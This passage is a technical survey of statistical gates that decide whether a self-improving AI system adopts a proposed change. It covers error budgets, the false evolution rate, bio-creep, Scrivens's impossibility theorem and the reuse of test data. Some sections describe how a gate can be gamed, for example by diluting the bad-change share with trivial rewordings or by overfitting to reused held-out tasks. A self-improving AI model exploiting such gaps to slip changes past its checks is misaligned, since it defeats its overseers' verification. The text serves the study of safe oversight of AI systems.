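COMPOSER's guarantee was only approximate. The system used a stopping rule by the statistician Arthur Nádas, which ends the test once the average saving is large enough relative to its estimated error. Gratch and DeJong acknowledge that the actual error rate could be somewhat above or below the stated one, but report that the approximation is very close in practice. When a candidate rule has no effect, however, this procedure amounts to checking a fixed-sample test after every problem. Given enough problems, it would adopt or discard the candidate by chance.

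PALO, a method from the same year, offered a stricter guarantee. Greiner's *Learning Effective Performance Systems* describes it as making a series of tested changes that, with high probability, ends at a system close to a local optimum, meaning that no single available change would improve it much. PALO used bounds closely related to Hoeffding's and limited the total error over the whole series. In Gratch and DeJong's experiments, it adopted no changes within the 100 training problems that COMPOSER learned from. They believed it would outperform all the other systems given enough examples.

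### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applies confidence bounds to an agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The user sets a minimum acceptable performance and an error probability $\delta$, which corresponds to alpha. The algorithm proposes a new policy only if existing data show, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the policy meets the minimum.

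The data come from earlier policies, so the algorithm has to estimate how a new policy would perform without trying it, by reweighting past experience. If the old policy showed an advertisement 20% of the time and the new one would show it 60% of the time, each past showing counts three times. The weights multiply over a sequence of actions, so ten such actions would give a weight of 59,049. The estimate is correct on average, but a few rare sequences can dominate it, so a reliable lower bound is important.

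The procedure has three steps:

1. Set aside one fifth of the data for choosing a candidate policy and the rest for testing it.
2. Search the smaller part for the single policy that seems best among those likely to pass the test.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for that policy on the larger part. If the bound reaches the required minimum, return the policy. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

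Splitting the data keeps the test's error probability from growing with the number of policies the search considers. The algorithm searches on one part of the data and tests a single policy on the other. If it instead tested two policies on all the data and returned either one that passed, its error probability could be as high as $2\delta$, and a real search considers far more than two.

The method must be able to return no change, because an algorithm that always has to return a new policy cannot guarantee that the policy is acceptable. As with any rejection, the cause may be too little data. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the strictest version of the method never changed the policy when given 50 recorded attempts, but found improvements when given 900.

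Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. The strictest caps very large weighted results and then applies an inequality similar in purpose to Hoeffding's. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true one. The second uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average follows a bell curve. The third, the bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty by drawing 2,000 new samples from the observed data. The last two need less data, but Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe" because their assumptions are only approximately true.

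In a simulation with 100,000 trials at each sample size and an allowed error rate of 5%, the strict bound made no errors, while the bootstrap's error rate was around 5%. The strict bound was therefore more cautious than necessary, like the Hoeffding bound on the 20 disagreements.

Thomas and colleagues also ran the procedure repeatedly, with the minimum fixed at the estimated performance of the original policy. Each test then supports the claim that a new policy is at least as good as the original, which is a weaker claim than that it beats the current policy. The limit $\delta$ applies to each round separately. Their paper stated that the error probability over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

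### What exactly the test certifies

The meaning of a passed test depends on what varied between its observations. If the test compares two frozen models on newly drawn tasks, the result concerns those two models' average scores. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) averages over the randomness of execution as well as over tasks.

Testing a claim about a training procedure requires different observations, each comparing two complete training runs, one with the old procedure and one with the new, using fresh random numbers. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image classifier. They trained three copies for 20 more rounds at different learning rates. The learning rate controls how strongly each training step changes the model. The copy with a rate of 0.01 beat the incumbent on 3,941 test draws and lost on 954, so the gate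 adopted it.

This shows that the adopted copy is more accurate than its predecessor on the collection of images the test drew from. It does not show that a rate of 0.01 would produce a better model in another run, or that the new rate caused the whole gain. On a separate set of images, the original model scored 65.4% and the adopted copy 77.4%, but a copy trained further at the old rate also improved, to 68.8%.

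Certifying the procedure would have taken far longer. Scoring both models on 25,000 draws took 31 seconds, but training one copy took about 23 minutes, so each observation in a fair comparison of two procedures would take about 47 minutes. With 25 such observations, the Hoeffding rule at the 5% level requires an average gain of 49 percentage points. In an earlier series of 25 paired training runs on another image task, Wu and colleagues measured an average gain of 2.35 points, which was too small for their bounds to certify.

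The difference in cost is especially important for recursive self-improvement, because a system that changes how it trains its successors is adopting a procedure.

A certificate also holds only for the incumbent that the change was tested against. Whenever COMPOSER adopted a rule, it discarded its statistics on all the remaining candidates, because they measured what each rule would add to the old planner. If two rules would eliminate the same wasted search, each can look valuable at first, but once the planner adopts one, the other may add little.

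## How does the risk of a wrong acceptance build up over many changes?

A 5% chance of a wrong acceptance may be tolerable for one change, but a self-improving system may test thousands, and the risk builds up. This is an old argument for requiring proofs. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave the example of engineers who verify a chip with machine-checked proofs because they can't patch it afterwards. He wrote that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, so an AI that proved its own changes correct might keep its goals stable through a very large number of changes.

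Yudkowsky made the argument more directly in an online reply to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post about the Singularity Institute's plan to design provably safe AI. He argued that if each self-modification has some small chance of corrupting the system's goals, however well the earlier ones went, then failure is nearly certain over a billion modifications. Designers who think their informal method has a 40% chance of working would therefore have almost no chance of success.

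If the chance of failure at each step is $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over a billion steps is 63%. Keeping that total to 1% would require a chance of about one in 100 billion at each step.

Proofs avoid this buildup because their main source of error is the axioms, which they all share. If an axiom is false, many changes may go wrong, but the chance that it is false does not rise with each new theorem. One objection, from the post that Yudkowsky was answering, is that even a provably safe design would contain implementation errors. That is a good reason to doubt that proofs make a system safe, but a bug present from the start does not add a new risk at every step.

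A gate that tests every candidate at the same significance level adds a new risk of false acceptance with each worthless candidate. At 5% per test, 20 worthless candidates give a $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$ chance of at least one false acceptance, and 100 give 99.4%. These figures assume that the tests err independently and that each has the full 5% chance of accepting a worthless candidate. The risk grows much faster with the greedy gate, which accepted a worthless candidate 41% of the time in the earlier example. At that rate, five such candidates would give a 93% chance of at least one false acceptance.

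The argument assumes that the chance of error stays roughly constant. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), another participant pointed out that if the chances of failure were 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total chance of failure would stay below 2% however many changes were made. A statistical gate can achieve this if the evidence required for acceptance gets stronger with each new candidate.

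Yudkowsky doubted that any statistical test could establish a failure probability of $10^{-100}$ without trying $10^{100}$ examples. The Hoeffding bound makes this possible for a claim about an average. At a significance level of $10^{-100}$, a measured lead of one percentage point on about 4.6 million tasks is enough. But if "failure" means a disaster that occurs on one task in $10^{100}$, no feasible sample would reveal it. Yudkowsky said that he would accept a statistical guarantee of the required strength if its assumptions were true, which he thought would be the difficulty. Statistical gates can therefore answer the compounding argument for average scores, but not for the corruption of goals that worried him.

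### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget, $\delta$, is the total probability of false acceptance allowed over a whole sequence of tests. It limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false acceptance in the sequence. One way to divide it is to give the $k$-th test the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

Since $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, almost everything cancels when the levels are added:

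$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = \delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right).$$

The total approaches $\delta$ but never exceeds it, so the number of tests doesn't have to be fixed in advance. With $\delta$ = 5%, the first three significance levels are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. If each test has 20 disagreements, the first candidate needs 15 wins, the second 16 and the third 17, so later improvements are harder to accept.

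Wu and colleagues describe several schedules. The table gives their levels for a budget of 5%, with a maximum of $K = 100$ tests for schedules that require one. $H_K$ is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$.

| Level of test $k$ | Needs a maximum number of tests? | Test 1 | Test 10 | Test 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta/K$ | Yes | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $\delta/(kH_K)$ | Yes | 0.96% | 0.096% | 0.0096% |
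| $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ | No | 2.5% | 0.045% | 0.0005% |
| $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ | No | 3.0% | 0.030% | 0.0003% |

The levels must shrink fast enough to keep their sum bounded. If the $k$-th test had a level of 5% divided by $k$, the levels would add up to 7.5% after two tests and 26% after a hundred, and the total would keep growing without limit.

The index $k$ must count every test the gate begins, including those that end in rejection or stop early. If it counted only acceptances, the gate would keep testing at 2.5% until a candidate passed, and 100 worthless candidates could have a 92% chance of producing a false acceptance. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues require the gate to record how much of the budget a test uses before any results are available, and they warn against letting a restart reset the count. The proposer can screen candidates on separate development data without using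 any of the budget, because screening alone can't lead to an acceptance.

### A guarantee for the whole sequence

Wu and colleagues prove that such a budget limits the risk over the entire sequence. Let $H_k$ be the event that the $k$-th candidate is no better than the incumbent it faces, and let $A_k$ be the event that the gate accepts it. A false acceptance occurs when both happen. Let $\mathcal{G}_k$ be the history before the test, including all earlier results, the chosen candidate and the level $\alpha_k$. The theorem assumes that each test keeps to its error rate given this history:

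$$\Pr(A_k \mid \mathcal{G}_k) \le \alpha_k \quad \text{whenever } H_k \text{ holds}.$$

The history determines which two versions the gate will compare, and therefore whether $H_k$ holds, although nobody running the process knows the answer. Let $\mathbf{1}_{H_k}$ equal 1 if $H_k$ holds and 0 if it does not. Averaging over all possible histories gives

$$\Pr(H_k \cap A_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{H_k}\Pr(A_k \mid \mathcal{G}_k)\big] \le \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_{H_k}\alpha_k] \le \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k].$$

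The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Hence

$$\Pr(\text{at least one false acceptance}) \le \sum_k \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k] \le \delta.$$

Each level can depend on earlier results, as long as it is fixed before its test and the levels never add up to more than $\delta$.

The union bound holds for any events, so the tests do not have to be independent. Take two tests of worthless candidates, each with a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.75%. If they always occur together, it is 5%, and if they never do, it is 10%. Dependence changes how much the errors overlap, but it can't push the total above 10%. This matters for self-improvement because the seventh candidate usually depends on which of the first six the gate accepted.

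Each test must still be valid given the history. Freezing the candidate and then drawing fresh tasks satisfies this condition. If the proposer has already seen the test tasks, the candidate may score well because it was fitted to them, and the chance of a false acceptance can then be far above $\alpha_k$.

Suppose the gate always uses the same measure $U$ and the system changes only when the gate accepts a candidate. If no false acceptance occurs, every accepted change raises $U$ and every rejection leaves it unchanged. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system's true score never falls, even if the run never ends.

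This is a much stronger guarantee than a 5% limit on each test. If many systems each ran for a lifetime with a 5% budget, on average at least 95% of them would never make a false acceptance. But the theorem doesn't limit how far the score might fall in the others. It doesn't guarantee progress either, since a gate that rejected every change would also stay within the budget.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

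A developer may not need to avoid every false acceptance. If a system has made 50 useful changes and one slightly harmful one, it is probably still much better than when it started. Gao and colleagues therefore designed their gate, TRUST, to limit the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes whose loss exceeds a stated tolerance.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance. TRUST counts an accepted change as unacceptable if it lowers the true score by $\varepsilon$ or more. If $R_T$ is the number of changes accepted over $T$ rounds and $F_T$ is the number of those that are unacceptable, then

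$$\text{FER}_\varepsilon(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F_T}{\max(R_T, 1)}\right].$$

The user chooses a limit $q$ on this rate, and TRUST treats $q$ as a budget. Let $B_t$ be the budget left before round $t$, $\rho_t$ the fraction of it to spend in that round, and $R_{t-1}$ the number of changes accepted so far. Up to a fixed maximum, the level of the test is

$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1} + 1),$$

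and the gate deducts only $\alpha_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$ from the budget. Past acceptances thus allow a higher level for the same deduction. For example, suppose the limit is 30% and the gate spreads it evenly over 30 rounds, so that each round costs one percentage point. Before any acceptance, the test level is 1%. After four acceptances it is 5%, and after nine it is 10%. The acceptances don't put anything back into the budget, but they make what is left go further.

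This works because one bad change makes up a smaller share of a longer list. If the gate accepts an unacceptable candidate in round $t$, the final list contains at least $R_{t-1}+1$ accepted changes, so that candidate makes up at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ of the list. The probability of accepting such a candidate is at most $\alpha_t$, so its expected contribution to the bad share is no greater than the amount the gate deducted, and the deductions add up to at most $q$. The proof doesn't require independent tests either, but it assumes that TRUST corrects sufficiently for its reuse of validation tasks.

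TRUST also uses a language model to rate how promising each candidate looks and to adjust the fraction $\rho_t$ accordingly. Poor ratings can waste the budget on bad candidates, but the guarantee still holds because the gate sets the level before it receives the round's test results.

The two kinds of control are equivalent when no candidate is acceptable. If the gate accepts anything in that case, 100% of its acceptances are bad, so limiting the false evolution rate to 30% also limits the chance of accepting anything to 30%. The two differ when good candidates are common, because the gate can then use much higher levels.

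Limiting the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptable still allows several bad outcomes. A rate of 30% could mean that three in ten accepted changes are unacceptable in every run, or that 30% of runs accept only unacceptable changes and all the changes accepted in the other runs are acceptable. The rate also doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the tolerance. If one of 20 accepted changes ruins the system and the rest are acceptable, the bad share is only 5%. A system that accepts 1,000 changes with a bad share of 10% has accepted 100 bad ones. Yudkowsky was concerned with failures that the system cannot undo, and for these a limit on the probability of even one failure is much more relevant.

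A proposer can also dilute the share with trivial changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, noticed this problem when they designed a similar ratio. A manufacturer could collect as many approvals as it liked by alternating between two models that are each an acceptable replacement for the other. They therefore divided the number of bad approvals by a count based on models that proved superior to the previous best. TRUST divides by all acceptances, so harmless but useless changes also entitle later candidates to easier tests. This could happen even if nobody intends to exploit the rule, since a language model can easily produce many rewordings of a prompt that make no real difference.

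### Controlling each decision only

ZayxShawn argues that a gate does not need any correction across rounds. PACE tests every candidate at the 5% level, which limits the expected number of false acceptances to 5% of the worthless candidates it tests. ZayxShawn acknowledges that this does not limit the probability of at least one false acceptance over a whole run.

ZayxShawn's case is partly practical, because in PACE's experiments a version that also controlled the share of false acceptances across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement available. ZayxShawn also objects that corrections for multiple tests require knowing the number of tests in advance. That is true of dividing the budget equally, but not of the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$.

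Controlling each decision also has the advantage that the false acceptances it permits are mostly harmless. In the earlier 100-task example, the 15-win test has a 2.1% chance of accepting a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent, and a 0.16% chance of accepting one that wins 40% of the disagreements and is therefore four points worse. Over 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 88% if all the candidates are only as good as the incumbent, but 15% if they are all four points worse.

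Drug regulators already accept something similar. Feng and colleagues observe that each clinical trial in effect gets its own allowance for error, regardless of earlier trials. This approach is reasonable when mistakes are small and later changes can repair them, but it is less suitable when a single bad change could do lasting damage, because the chance of accepting one grows with the number of tests.

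### Small losses that pass every test

Losses can also build up even when every test gives the correct result. A candidate passes a non-inferiority test if it is at most a set margin worse than the incumbent. Regulators use such tests for drugs that offer another advantage, such as fewer side effects. If the margin is five points and each new drug is four points worse than the last, ten correct approvals lower effectiveness by 40 points. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep.

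Feng and colleagues studied bio-creep in medical software, which manufacturers can modify far more quickly than drugs. Wu and colleagues name this work as a main forerunner of their own. Feng's group considered programs that classify patients as having a disease or not, and measured their sensitivity (the share of sick patients they identify) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear). They defined a modification as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five percentage points and at least one rises.

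In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the manufacturer always proposed a model that was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the two measures each time. Each proposal was acceptable by itself, but any two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. They ran the simulation 50 times, each for 200 time steps with at least 200 new patient records per step.

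The original model's sensitivity and specificity were both about 79%. A policy called Reset, which tested each proposal at the 5% level against the most recently approved model, made about nine changes per run and ended near 72% on both measures. Another policy required each proposal to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. It made about one change per run and ended near 78%.

Feng and colleagues designed this simulation to provoke bio-creep, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice. When the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved, Reset finished at 80%, as high as any other policy. A manufacturer could cause a steady decline without malice, by seeking a cheaper or simpler model or by repeatedly overfitting to its training data. An agent that rewrites its own prompts to save computing time could do the same.

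Comparing every candidate with the original version limits the total loss, but the system can still lose any gains it has made since. In the simulation with alternating periods, a policy of this kind approved 42 changes and finished at 75%. The policy that compared each proposal with all earlier approved models approved only two changes and finished at 80%.

The extra comparisons don't have to use more of the risk budget. The gate can compare the candidate with earlier versions from oldest to newest, test each comparison at the full level alpha, and stop at the first failure. If the candidate is unacceptable compared with any of them, the gate can approve it only by wrongly passing the first such comparison, which happens with probability at most alpha. The extra comparisons do take more computation, and the gate has to keep the earlier versions or their results.

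TRUST tests for non-inferiority against the incumbent, as Reset does. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set the tolerance at ten percentage points per change and ran 30 rounds. A system that started at 80% and accepted five changes that each lowered its score by nine points would end at 35%, yet none of the five would count towards the false evolution rate. Gao and colleagues' lower bound on the final gain does subtract the expected loss from every accepted change, including losses within the tolerance.

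Losses of two or five points are a more realistic concern than nine-point losses, which would rarely pass because a test of ordinary size can hardly distinguish them from ten-point losses. Suppose a conventional non-inferiority test has a ten-point margin, a 5% level and 200 tasks, and the two versions disagree on 20% of the tasks. It would accept a nine-point loss about 9% of the time, a five-point loss nearly half the time and a two-point loss about 80% of the time. If ten successive candidates each scored two points lower than the version they were meant to replace, the test would accept about eight of them on average, lowering the score by about 16 points.

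The true scores hardly declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the wide tolerance did little harm with those proposers and tasks. Their proof that TRUST will eventually accept nearly all real improvements, given enough data, also requires a tolerance above zero. But the guarantee itself doesn't prevent a long decline in small steps. To prevent one, the gate would also have to compare each candidate with the best earlier version or limit the total loss over the whole run.

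## Does a fixed lifetime risk budget bring improvement to a halt?

A gate that spreads a fixed risk budget over an unlimited number of tests has to make the tests increasingly strict, which also makes real improvements harder to accept. Eventually the gate might prevent bad changes only because it rejects almost every change.

A fixed lifetime risk budget can halt improvement if each test is small. With a 5% budget, the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ sets the permitted error rate for the $k$th test, with $\delta = 0.05$. A candidate with a 70% chance of winning each of 20 disagreements then has a 42% chance of passing if it is tested first, but only a 3.5% chance if it is tested tenth, when it needs 18 wins. From the 229th test on, the gate cannot accept any candidate, because the permitted error rate is below the one-in-a-million chance that a worthless candidate wins all 20.

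Statisticians call this problem alpha-death. Feng and colleagues encountered it in their work on medical software, where a policy that limits errors over an infinite period draws down its error budget and never replenishes it.

### How much power the budget costs

Wu and colleagues repeated their power calculation at the stricter significance levels that a lifetime budget requires. The candidate again has a 55% chance of winning each of at most 512 comparisons, so its true gain is 0.10 when a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The table compares the betting test that stakes one fifth of its wealth with the best possible test on the same data.

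| Test | Level | Power of the betting test | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test, without a lifetime budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st under the budget | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The low power is partly due to the betting test. At this stake, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins slightly more than 55% of comparisons, and this candidate wins slightly too few. But the last column shows that even a better test could not restore high power by the tenth attempt without more data. By the usual normal approximation, an efficient test needs about 1,700 comparisons to reach 80% power at the tenth level.

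The loss is much smaller when improvements are large. Wu and colleagues simulated runs of 40 rounds and compared the budgeted gate with one that tests every candidate at 5%. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the budgeted gate accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per run, and the other gate accepted 1.30. When the largest available gain was 0.25, the averages were 5.03 and 5.36.

### Scrivens's impossibility theorem

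Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that the conflict is fundamental. The theorem concerns gates that try to separate safe changes from unsafe ones, but the same mathematics applies to separating real improvements from worthless candidates. Let $\alpha_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts a bad candidate at step $n$, and $\pi_n$ the probability that it accepts a good one. Scrivens asks for two things:

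$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \alpha_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \pi_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite. The second means that if every candidate were good, the expected number of acceptances would grow without limit. Scrivens defends the second condition by arguing that a self-improving system has no natural stopping point, so any finite target would be arbitrary.

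According to the theorem, no gate can meet both conditions if good and bad candidates produce overlapping evidence and $\alpha_n$ falls at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1. The schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ falls this fast, with $p = 2$.

The proof starts from the likelihood ratio $R(x)$, which is how many times more probable the evidence $x$ is for a good candidate than for a bad one. The probability of accepting a good candidate equals the average of $R$ over bad candidates, counting only the evidence on which the gate accepts. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives, for any $a > 1$,

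$$\pi_n \le \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[R^a]\big)^{1/a}\,\alpha_n^{\,1-1/a}.$$

The first factor depends on how well the evidence separates good candidates from bad, not on the gate's rule. The theorem assumes that this factor is finite for a large enough $a$. If the factor is the same at every step, the sum of the $\pi_n$ is at most a constant times the sum of $n^{-p(1-1/a)}$. The latter sum is finite when $p(1-1/a) > 1$, which holds for $a > p/(p-1)$.

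Suppose the evidence is a single normally distributed measurement, and good candidates score one standard deviation higher than bad ones on average. Taking $a = 3$ gives $\pi_n \le 2.72\,\alpha_n^{2/3}$. Under the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ with a 5% budget, these bounds add up to about 1.1, so the gate would accept at most about one candidate on average, even if every candidate in an endless run were a real improvement.

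### The ceiling for a run of known length

A gate that knows how many tests it will run can do better by dividing the budget equally. For evidence that follows a bell curve, Scrivens shows that with $N$ tests and a total risk of $B$, the expected number of good candidates accepted is at most

$$N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Delta$ is the separation between good and bad candidates in standard deviations. With $\Delta = 1$ and $B = 1$, the ceiling is about 9 acceptances in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. Scrivens compares the last figure with 500,000 acceptances for a verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe, assuming it can prove half of the safe ones.

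A total risk of 1 is generous, since it allows one bad acceptance on average if every candidate is bad. With a total of 5%, the ceiling for a million steps falls to about eight. The ceiling still rises as the planned run gets longer, so even this budget slows improvement rather than setting a final limit on it.

Scrivens also acknowledges an exception to the impossibility theorem. If $\alpha_n$ falls more slowly, for example in proportion to $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, the total risk is still finite, but the best possible gate may accept an unlimited number of good candidates. This is possible because a stricter test favors good candidates over bad ones by a larger ratio. With a separation of one standard deviation, a test at the 5% level is about five times as likely to accept a good candidate as a bad one, and a test at the one-in-a-million level is 87 times as likely. If $\alpha_n$ falls slowly enough,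 the growth in this ratio makes up for the decline in $\alpha_n$. The gate would still accept good candidates very rarely, because the ceiling for a run of any given length applies to every schedule.

### Bounded evidence

Wu and colleagues prove a related result, their Proposition 1, which has no exception for slow schedules but makes a stronger assumption. It requires a constant $C$ such that no test result is ever more than $C$ times as probable for the actual candidate as for a worthless one. The chance of accepting the $k$-th candidate is then at most $C\alpha_k$. Adding these up gives

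$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of acceptances}] \le C\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k] \le C\delta.$$

Since the expected number is finite, the gate almost surely stops accepting changes at some point.

Tests that use at most 512 win-or-lose comparisons meet this assumption. Their most convincing possible result is 512 straight wins, which a worthless candidate achieves with probability $2^{-512}$, so $C$ is at most $2^{512}$. Measurements that follow a bell curve don't meet it, because a high enough value can be arbitrarily convincing. This is why Scrivens's theorem has an exception that this proposition lacks.

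The proposition gives no useful estimate of when acceptances will stop, because with 512 comparisons and a 5% budget, its bound on the number of acceptances is about $10^{153}$. Wu and colleagues also stress that a lifetime limit on false acceptances doesn't by itself mean improvement must end, since the proposition's assumption may not hold for a gate that gathers more evidence for later tests.

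### What happens if the tests can grow

Both results assume a limit on the strength of the evidence for each decision. Scrivens extends the theorem to evidence that changes over time, but only if the separation between good and bad candidates stays bounded. A statistical gate can usually increase this separation by running more tasks.

Scrivens's ceiling is built on the same formula as the power of an ordinary z-test, which *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives in terms of the level, the effect size and the sample size. For a true gain $\mu$, measured on $n$ independent tasks whose score differences have standard deviation $\sigma$, the separation is

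$$\Delta = \frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

A separation of 1 thus means that the test has so few tasks that the true gain only equals the measurement's standard error. Such a test has only 26% power even at the 5% level. With 25 times as many tasks, the separation would be 5, and the ceiling for a million steps would rise from 87 to about 597,000, which is more than Scrivens's figure for the verifier.

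The required sample grows slowly because the chance of a misleading average falls exponentially with the number of tasks. Wu and colleagues show that a fixed-size Hoeffding test at level $\alpha$ accepts a candidate with gain $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

Under the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, $\ln(1/\alpha_k)$ grows only about twice as fast as $\ln k$. The next table applies the condition with a 5% budget and 80% power.

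| Test | Tasks to detect a 10-point gain | Tasks to detect a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,030 | 8,140 |
| 10th | 3,270 | 13,080 |
| 1,000th | 5,770 | 23,060 |
| 1,000,000th | 9,260 | 37,020 |

The millionth test needs about 4.5 times as many tasks as the first, though the ratio depends on the statistical method. If the versions disagree on every task, the z-test formula gives about 790 tasks for the first test and 6,900 for the millionth, almost nine times as many, but both counts are lower than those behind the 4.5 ratio. In either case the number of tasks grows logarithmically with the number of tests, and a gate with enough tasks keeps its 80% power for candidates with the stated gain, however long the run.

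A larger sample helps only if the test can use it, and the betting test in Wu and colleagues' calculation would need a smaller stake to detect a 0.10 gain reliably. More tasks also don't help if they don't reveal the difference that matters. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 between safe and unsafe changes in three physical systems. If a gate for such a system can use only a fixed set of features, the separation cannot increase, and the theorem is a serious obstacle.

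*Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes a system that keeps the power of its tests constant in a similar way. Many researchers test hypotheses on one shared database, and everyone who runs a test pays for some new data. In the paper's example, a researcher needs 857 samples for a test at the 5% level with 90% power. Another researcher's test then uses 0.1 percentage points of the error budget, which lowers the first researcher's level to 4.9%. Adding six samples restores the power to 90%.

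For many common tests, the number of new samples per test stays bounded even if the tests never end, while the probability of making any false discovery stays within the original budget. A fixed lifetime budget therefore does not have to exhaust a gate's power. However, the scheme reuses old samples and keeps the data hidden from the researchers who propose the hypotheses.

A gate's budget can also be replenished under a weaker guarantee. In alpha-investing, each acceptance adds to the budget, so testing can continue as long as improvements keep turning up. The rule limits roughly the share of acceptances that are false, rather than the chance of any false acceptance. Feng and colleagues' policies count errors only within a recent window, so the budget recovers as old tests drop out of the window.

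### How much of the worry remains

Scrivens's second condition counts acceptances, which is a poor measure of progress. A system whose successive gains are 0.1 percentage points, 0.01, 0.001 and so on can accept infinitely many changes and improve by less than 0.12 points in total, while another might gain 50 points from five changes. Cai and colleagues instead measure the total improvement over a run, and prove that with high probability it is at least the sum of the lower bounds that the gate calculated for each accepted change.

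On a fixed measure scored from 0 to 100%, no gate can let a system keep improving by a given amount forever. A system that starts at 20% can make at most 80 improvements of one percentage point each, whether it accepts them by test or by proof. After that, it needs a harder measure to show further improvement.

If most candidates are worthless, the number of tests can still be very large, but stricter levels account for little of the extra work. Suppose one proposer produces one real improvement in every ten candidates and another produces one in every thousand. The hundredth improvement then arrives at around the 1,000th test for the first proposer and the 100,000th for the second. By the Hoeffding condition, the 100,000th test needs about 40% more tasks than the 1,000th, so most of the extra work comes from running 100 times as many tests.

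Small gains are a bigger problem than the budget. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample, which is nearly as large an increase as the Hoeffding test requires between the first test and the millionth. This fourfold increase also applies to a gate without a lifetime budget. If real improvements get smaller as a system gets better, testing them will require large samples however the gate allocates its risk.

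The worry is also fully justified when no more data is available for the gate. HumanEval has 164 problems, far fewer than the Hoeffding condition requires for even the first test of a 10-point gain. A developer who relies on a benchmark of that size has to accept low power, give up the lifetime guarantee, or find new tasks.

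## What goes wrong when the same test data judge many changes?

A developer who runs out of new tasks will usually reuse the old ones. The tests described so far assume that the test tasks had no influence on the candidate, and reuse breaks this assumption. After the gate's first decision, the incumbent depends partly on which tasks were in the held-out set. The next candidate starts from that incumbent, so the set is no longer fully held out, even if the proposer never sees any of the tasks.

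A gate normally uses its test tasks as a sample from the population $P$. Reusing them can do harm because a system can get better at the sample without getting better at anything else. Reuse would be harmless if the only aim were to do well on those particular tasks.

### Learning the test from its scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much contestants in a machine-learning competition can learn about the hidden test answers from their scores alone. In these competitions, a public leaderboard scores every submission on the same hidden answers. Suppose there are 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about them submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half of these score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps that half and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined submission will score about 61% on these questions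 but still 50% on new ones. In general, with $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Reusing test data can inflate scores even when nobody cheats. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. A self-improving agent does something similar when it keeps many small changes that each seemed to help and then measures the total gain on the same tasks.

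### The winner's curse

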